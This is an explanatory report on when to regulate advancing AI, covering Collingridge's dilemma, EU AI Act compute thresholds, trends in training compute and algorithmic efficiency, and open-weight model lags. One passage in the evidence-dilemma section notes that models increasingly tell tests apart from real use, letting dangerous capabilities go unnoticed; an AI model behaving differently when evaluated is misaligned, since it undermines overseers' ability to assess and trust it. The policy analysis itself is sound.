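# Timing AI regulation and arms control as AI capabilities advance

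## What is the timing problem in AI governance?

Governments take months or years to make a law or treaty, and the AI systems it covers can change a great deal in that time. The timing problem in AI governance is therefore how to decide when to act. Legislators have to judge how early they can write a rule that will still fit the technology when it takes effect, and how long the rule will fit after that.

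The European Union ran into this problem while legislators were still writing its AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, the Commission sorted AI by use. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put requirements on high-risk ones, such as marking exams, assisting in surgery or checking travel documents. It left video games and spam filters alone. The Commission also offered a single "future-proof" definition of AI.

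*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that a chatbot such as ChatGPT does not fit easily into any of the EU AI Act's risk categories, because the same model can mark an exam, write a sonnet and find a bug in a program. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein and colleagues write that this popularity surprised EU legislators. The scale probably did, but the idea of general-purpose AI was not new to them. Six days after the launch, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced a position with new provisions for such systems (*Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act*, 2022). The provisions were thin, since the Council left it to a later act to specify how the high-risk requirements would apply. Parliament's draft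 of June 2023 was the first to take full account of the new systems, and the final law of 2024 has separate duties for general-purpose models.

Leicht (2025) argues in *A Moving Target* that the drafters repeatedly wrote rules for the technical paradigm of the day, which then changed. For example, the late addition included a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which extra duties apply. Developers then began to get large gains from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Leicht's criticism is a little harsh, because the drafters also gave the Commission the power to amend the threshold later. But developers did change how they built the leading systems at least twice between the first proposal and when the law began to apply.

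### Collingridge's dilemma

The general timing problem predates modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can easily steer a technology while it is young, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

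Both halves of the timing problem come from widespread use. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects only become evident once people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. That embedding also makes the technology hard to change. In 2019, a legislator could easily have put almost any condition on large language models, since hardly anyone depended on them, but would have had little idea which condition to choose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that by early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI and companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure behind it.

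Collingridge still saw ways to control technology despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work, which is largely about how to make decisions whose mistakes are tolerable. He advised keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error. He also preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones that need specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI (the most capable systems in existence at a given time, including unreleased ones) has instead come to depend on a few very large units of this kind.

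His picture also assumes a single technology that is easy to change at first and becomes entrenched over time. AI fits this only in part, because new generations arrive while the previous one is still spreading. A regulator can therefore face both halves of the dilemma at once, with a deployed generation that is hard to change and a coming one whose effects are unknown.

### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

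Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for a narrower problem, the inability of legislatures, agencies and courts to keep up with technical change. The lag leaves some activities under obsolete rules and others under none. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of the US Copyright Act of 1976. Its drafters tried to use technology-neutral terms, but home video recorders and later digital streaming still led to disputes they had not foreseen. According to the paper, lawmakers in this position end up choosing between "reckless action (regulation without sufficient facts)" and paralysis.

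*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem in AI as worsening Collingridge's dilemma, and many specialists expect regulation to keep lagging behind AI. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. 81% of the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave regulatory gaps. This figure measures expert opinion, not the lag itself, and one respondent objected that the claim that regulation must trail innovation is old and "not universally true".

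A parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but it might still not know what to enact. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts with backing from over 30 countries and international bodies, calls this the "evidence dilemma". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explain that capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about how those changes affect society. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society unprotected. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave a starker warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible for those who wait. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used the first edition's wording in its advice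 to the state.

Some of the slowness is ordinary, because harms have to happen before anyone can count them. Bengio and colleagues note, for instance, that AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited. Other causes are specific to AI. Developers have commercial reasons to keep important information private. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a system will do in real use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed.

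The assessment's organisers have the same trouble keeping up with AI as its readers. The 2026 edition came out in February and covers research published before December 2025. The organisers had already introduced shorter interim updates because the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

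### Measuring AI by computation

To write rules that apply only to the most advanced AI, regulators need a way to identify it. They have mostly used training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations carried out to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers written with a decimal point. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

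*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, it performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. A developer would need roughly 4,000 A100s running for three months to reach that threshold, and more in practice, because chips in real training runs fall short of their rated speed.

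There is less agreement about which computation to count than about the unit. Developers first train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it in further stages. The AI Act counts all the computation used in training, and its recitals mention fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements have since come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training, which makes it harder to justify leaving out the later stages.

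Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, including any long reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A developer can improve a model's performance on hard problems by using more inference compute, without increasing its training compute.

Training methods also improve. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises with better algorithms and better data. To compare models from different years, researchers combine it with training compute into a single figure, effective compute:

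$$E = C \times A$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP and $A$ is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP on the reference date, when $A = 1$. Later, improved methods can reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute, so $A = 4$. A second developer then trains a model with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which gives it an effective compute of $5 \times 10^{24} \times 4 = 2 \times 10^{25}$. The second model used half as much compute as the first and stayed below a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but it should be more capable.

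A rule based on effective compute would cover the second developer, and Heim and Koessler agree that it tracks risk better than the raw count. But nobody can measure $A$ directly. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing old and new methods, and the estimate can depend on which capability they test and how large the models are.

Raw training compute is a cruder measure, but regulators can get it. Developers can calculate it at low cost and estimate it before training, because they have to plan and pay for the run, whereas capabilities only become apparent afterwards. An outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning how the model works. Runs large enough to cross a threshold cost millions of dollars, so a threshold spares universities and small firms. The US executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more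 than $10^{26}$ operations. Pistillo and colleagues describe this as the first compute threshold in force, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both papers recommend thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

The concentrated supply of chips gives governments a second reason to focus regulation on computation. A few firms, Nvidia above all, design the chips for large training runs. Most of them rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture the chips, and TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for its most advanced lithography machines. This makes chips easier to control than algorithms, which can be emailed abroad. Collingridge distrusted large, specialised plant because it is inflexible, but regulators can also count and inspect it.

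### Four kinds of intervention

Governments can act on information about AI, access to it, its development, or society's defences against it. Each type of measure has its own lead time, which is the delay between deciding to act and the measure taking effect. If a dangerous capability is two years away and a system of inspections takes three years to build, a government that waits for proof of the danger will not have inspections in place when the capability arrives.

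Information measures include duties to report on large training runs, test models and disclose incidents, as well as legal protection for whistleblowers. Leicht thinks such transparency rules depend least on any particular technical paradigm but are too modest to settle the large questions by themselves. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that these measures should come first, because policymakers who want evidence should start with rules that help to produce it. A reporting duty can start fairly soon because nobody has to show beforehand that a model is dangerous. It takes longer to hire people who can interpret the reports and to build tests that a model cannot recognise as tests.

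Access measures limit who can obtain chips or models. Export controls can stop new chip sales within days, but buyers can keep using the chips they already have, so the effect builds over years as those chips age and rivals add newer ones. Limits on releasing a model take effect almost immediately. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, they must be in place before release because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers cannot recall it afterward.

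A cap on training compute or a pause in AI development would slow or stop the advance of the frontier as soon as developers complied, but preparing either takes time. Governments have to agree on what to limit, and if several countries take part, each needs a way to detect secret training runs by the others.

The fourth kind of measure makes society harder to harm, without changing AI itself. Bengio and colleagues list stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. A water utility or a hospital can take years to replace insecure software, so this work has to begin well before anyone knows which model will pose the threat or who will build it. It also depends least on accurate forecasts, because a hospital benefits from secure computers even if an AI-assisted attack never comes.

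## How fast does the capability frontier move, and what moves it?

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, tracks the capability frontier with an index that combines the results of many tests. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this kind of reasoning had been improving by 6 points a year. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) are 8 points apart.

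Epoch needs an index because single benchmarks stop being informative so quickly. Within a year or two of a new benchmark's launch, the best models may answer nearly every question, and their scores then no longer show which is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

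$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

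The equation summarizes a model's capabilities in one number, which hides some differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. A regulator worried about one skill, such as finding flaws in software, can't assume that skill improves at the same pace as the index.

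### Training compute and spending

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 4 to 6), which means it doubles roughly every five months. The largest run Epoch knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than 20 times its estimate for GPT-4, released two years earlier. Such figures are getting harder to find. Epoch labels the Grok 4 number speculative, and its table of models has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

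Most of the growth in compute comes from spending. Epoch finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together these give $3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$, close to the observed growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that over the past decade hardware improved at about the same rate, 1.5 times a year, but investment grew only 2.5 times a year. Chips seem to be improving at the same pace as before, while developers are increasing their budgets faster than before.

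Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Only part of such spending goes to training. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The biggest cloud companies expect to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), though some of that goes to leases, power contracts and upkeep.

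Two limits could slow the growth in training compute. The first is the length of training runs, which developers have been extending about 1.4-fold each year, accounting for about a third of the growth. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile, and on current trends the leading developers will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval, 2025 to 2029). They could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster, but the second limit is chip supply. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. The leading labs' compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the supply, though they probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute. As their share rises, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on the pace of chip production.

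A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and is hard to hide, so outsiders get some warning of the next increase in computing power, but not of a better algorithm.

### Computation after pre-training

Developers can improve a model without a larger pre-training run. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The gains over this 18-month period came from post-training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The size of OpenAI's training runs would therefore have been a misleading measure of its progress.

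Reinforcement learning also trained these models to reason for longer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch estimated in 2025 that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, the first reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the training compute. But scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of reasoning, so each further gain of the same size requires several times as much inference compute as the last.

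Running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from a group at MIT, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Competition and cheaper chips explain some of that fall. Excluding both, the group estimates that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of roughly 1.5 to 7 for this figure. Hardware makers have also improved memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand still appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

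A model's capability now depends partly on how much reasoning it is allowed to do after training. A safety test that allows only a little reasoning can therefore understate what the same model will do for a customer who pays for more.

### How researchers estimate efficiency gains

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of these drivers to measure. Newer models clearly match older models' scores with less training compute, but estimates of how much less differ by more than a factor of ten. Nearly all these estimates come from either fitting a statistical model to past systems or drawing a line through the models that reach a given score with the least training compute.

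The usual baseline is a statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's size and training data to its performance, and added two terms for efficiency:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N q_N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D q_D)^{\beta}}$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts text, and $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and $D$ is the amount of training data. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are estimated constants. The efficiency terms $q_N$ and $q_D$ grow exponentially with the calendar year. Doubling $q_D$ has the same effect as doubling the data, so the growth of these terms measures how much compute developers save.

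Ho and Besiroglu's team analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about threefold a year. The original 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly a 2- to 6-fold reduction a year. A later calculation with updated data widened the annual range to between 1.5- and 64-fold.

The weak point is the assumption about $q_N$ and $q_D$. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that it gives every developer equally good algorithms in any one year. Some developers are ahead, and they may take their lead into account when choosing how much to scale. A company with excellent algorithms might use less data because it can win without more, or it might use more because the companies with the best algorithms also tend to have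 the best data engineers. The equation can't separate this hidden quality from the effect of the data, so the method overstates progress if better developers use less data and understates it if they use more. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

Whitfill doesn't claim to know which case is real, but offers some evidence. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a $\beta$ of around 0.37, whereas the 2024 study got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has $\beta$ in its denominator, so this suggests that the study overstated the exponential growth rate (not the yearly multiple) about ninefold. Dividing the growth rate behind a threefold yearly gain by nine would leave a gain of only about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the studies differ in many other ways. In separate work from 2025,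 Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated a threefold yearly gain, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. The criticism is a good reason to distrust narrow intervals, but it doesn't establish that progress is slow.

Ho, Denain and colleagues tried another statistical approach, using families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods. They compared models within a family to estimate how much extra compute alone improves capability, then attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better software. Epoch AI summarizes the result as a yearly drop of about six times in the training compute needed for the same capability. But the estimate of compute's effect uses only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the interval around the sixfold figure runs from 2 to 50.

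*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of a series of scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across the scores was 16-fold a year. Scher's weighted average, which favoured scores with more data, was almost 60-fold.

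Each of these lines is fitted to only a handful of models, so a single outlier can change its slope. The yearly fall in required compute was twofold at one score and 30,000-fold at another. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with far less, but as Scher says, algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. When a reader objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama model were driving the result, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The method also leaves out the compute used for long reasoning, and developers have learned to train for popular tests, both of which make newer models look more efficient. Scher's overall estimate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

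*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) reviews this literature and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 baseline, this estimate covers post-training as well as pre-training. Ho warns that the best guess might change from one day to the next.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that agree on a lower figure: the 2024 study, *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that figure than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models and the 2024 study measures the cost of pre-training them.

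### Better data and larger scale

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency seems too fast given the changes developers have made to their algorithms. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient. Yet Ho notes that their designs are not very different.

Better data may explain much of the gap. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers got better at training models mainly by moving from raw web pages to filtered text and synthetic data, which other models generate for training. Millidge also sees signs that improvements to the algorithms themselves, such as reinforcement learning and new optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training), have begun to contribute more.

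Distillation can save even more compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which are much richer training material than ordinary text. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But researchers usually count only the student's compute. Including the teacher's would eliminate the saving on a single student, though a developer who already has access to a teacher does save that much.

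*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the role of data directly by training small models (up to $10^{19}$ FLOP each) with combinations of public model recipes and datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Moving from 2019 data to 2025 data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while moving to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold cut expected if the two gains multiplied.

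The experiment probably overstates the contribution of data. Small models benefit most from clean text because they have little capacity to waste, and the test consisted mainly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions. The experiment also left out synthetic data. Patel and Han point out that filtering the existing web can bring only limited gains, so future gains from data depend on how well synthetic text can extend it.

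The other explanation is that some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger fraction of compute the more compute a developer uses. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. In small models, all the changes they tested, including the change of basic architecture, together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

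They then trained two architectures at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece after another. The other was the Transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies today's language models. In both cases the removable part of the loss fell as a power of compute, $L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$, but the exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. If a Transformer trains with compute $C$, an LSTM needs $G$ times as much to match it, and setting the two losses equal gives

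$$G \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 \,-\, 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in $C$ therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at one performance level and 29-fold at a better one.

The second large contribution came from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model, but the 2022 "Chinchilla" study showed that developers should increase model size and data equally. Following the older advice wastes more compute as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute budget in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, including 352-fold from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers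 and 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation is very long. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Ho described an earlier version of the work as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The total gain would be about 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and about 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. The same two innovations account for most of the gain across that range, so the finding about where the gains came from is more robust than the total.

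If the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues holds, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on which older design is used as the baseline. They consider a series of Transformers that share the same mixture-of-experts design and differ only in how much compute their developer uses. The efficiency of these models rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms would then come from using more compute, so a cap on compute would slow that progress as well as the growth in compute.

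| Source | Coverage | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 6× | 2–50× (95%) |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Fitted lines | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80%, around an overall view of 20×) |
| Ho | All training | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
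| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (if the exponent gap varies by 25%) |
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, 2019–2025 | Small experiments | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |

The experiments give much lower rates than the studies of real models, partly because they are small and leave out distillation and post-training, which developers now rely on heavily. Studies of real models overestimate the rate when they treat distilled models as needing little compute or count the effects of training for the test as general ability. For models since 2023, a several-fold gain per year fits most of the evidence. A policymaker who needs a number would do better to check that a rule still works at both 2-fold and 50-fold gains per year than to pick a number in between.

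### Leaders and followers

Better methods let leading developers reach new capabilities and let everyone else reach existing ones more cheaply. Policy debates often confuse the two effects, which Scher calls frontier progress and catch-up progress. Scher warns that a rate measured for one does not apply to the other. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the earlier model and the later one that matches it both exist. Measuring frontier progress properly would require training a model with 2023 methods and 2026 compute, which nobody has a reason to pay for.

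Followers have an easier task than leaders because they know the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can often train on the leader's outputs. This training, called distillation, helps a follower match a stronger model, but as Ho notes, it doesn't give a leader a way to surpass its own best model with the same compute. So even if followers catch up at a rate of 20-fold a year, the leaders' effective compute may be growing much more slowly.

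Suppose a company first reaches some dangerous capability with $10^{26}$ FLOP. A year later, a follower would need about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP if the compute required falls threefold a year, $10^{25}$ if it falls tenfold, and less than $2 \times 10^{24}$ if it falls 60-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses this range of 3 to 60 and notes that a legal compute threshold would have to fall as well. Meanwhile, the leader would be working on something more capable, with perhaps five times as much compute as before.

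The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5. It scores 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly a tenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5. By the time Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scores 154.

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so its users can remove its safeguards. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, slightly more than the three months or so that its *Open-weight models* gives for October 2025. The gap is longer for hacking skills. Epoch put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK government's AI Security Institute at four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the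 frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and Epoch records gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

A lag of only a few months can still mean a large gap in capability if the leading models have just improved sharply. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

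Models that run on consumer hardware are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Training these models still requires a much larger cluster.

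All these lags start when a company releases its model, but companies have their models for some time before that. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. A government that first learns of a dangerous capability from a public release may have only four to seven months before anyone can download a similar model. With access to unreleased models, it could start preparing several months sooner.

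## What happens to a fixed compute threshold as the technology improves?

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow as the technology improves. Developers use more compute every year, so more models cross the threshold, many of them far behind the capability frontier. Training also gets more efficient, so a run below the threshold can reach capabilities that used to require one well above it.

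Both problems already affect the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, with $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scores about as well as GPT-5, is only $6 \times 10^{24}$. If those estimates are right, the AI Act's presumption of "high impact capabilities" covers GPT-4 but not the far more capable Kimi K2.5. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model first.

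### More models above the threshold

Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so the largest runs exceed a fixed threshold by another factor of ten about every 17 months. Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI lists, used about 50 times the compute set by the EU's threshold. Developers trailing the leaders are scaling up too, so more of them cross the threshold over time.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models will exceed fixed compute thresholds. They projected the total compute that developers will use for training each year, divided it among training runs of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in past years, and counted the runs above each threshold. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above $10^{26}$, with a median of 81. They also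 expect the number of models added each year to keep growing.

Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33 public models at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP. The total would have to grow by about 60% a year to reach Kumar and Manning's median, which seems modest when the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months.

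The figure of 33 is less certain than it looks. Epoch rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from test scores, and when it tried that method on models with known compute, the answers were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For some models, such as OpenAI's o3, it gives no figure and just judges that the training run must have been large enough. It also lists 22 other models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Developers know their own compute, so a regulator can ask them, but the public can't be sure which models the law covers.

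Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method from Kumar and Manning's and gets a broadly similar result for the $10^{26}$ threshold. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and assumes that the sizes of other models will be distributed below it much as they have been since 2010. The median projection is about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Interpolating between those gives a little over 100 by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment levels off after the computing clusters already under construction, and 528 if investors pay for a trillion-dollar cluster.

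These counts depend on what a regulator treats as one model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated every released variant separately would cover many more models.

The later arrivals also tend to be smaller companies, because chips keep getting cheaper and the cost of a training run of fixed size halves roughly every 21 months. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, has made this his main objection to a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which would set its threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP. He wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts today's leading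 models at around $10^{27}$ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks is right about the direction, but "most of Silicon Valley" exaggerates the scale for this decade. Even the top of Kumar and Manning's range is 306 models worldwide, and the biggest developers will account for several each.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far can limit how many models it covers. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. Their median forecast stays between 14 and 16 new models a year through 2028, a workload a small agency could plan for. But such a threshold rises about fivefold a year, so the compute needed for older capabilities falls below it sooner than it would fall below a fixed threshold.

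### How long a capability stays above the threshold

Suppose a developer first reaches some capability with training compute $C$, and catch-up progress then divides the compute needed by $g$ every year. After $t$ years a follower needs $C/g^t$. The follower can stay under a threshold $T$ once $C/g^t = T$, and taking logarithms gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln g}$$

If a capability first appears at $10^{26}$ FLOP and the threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP, followers can reach the capability below the threshold once the compute needed has fallen tenfold. That takes about 2.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, one year if it falls tenfold a year, and about seven months if it falls 60-fold a year. Published estimates of catch-up progress cover that whole range, so nobody can say with much confidence which rate is closest.

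| Capability first reached with | Threshold | $g = 3$ | $g = 10$ | $g = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
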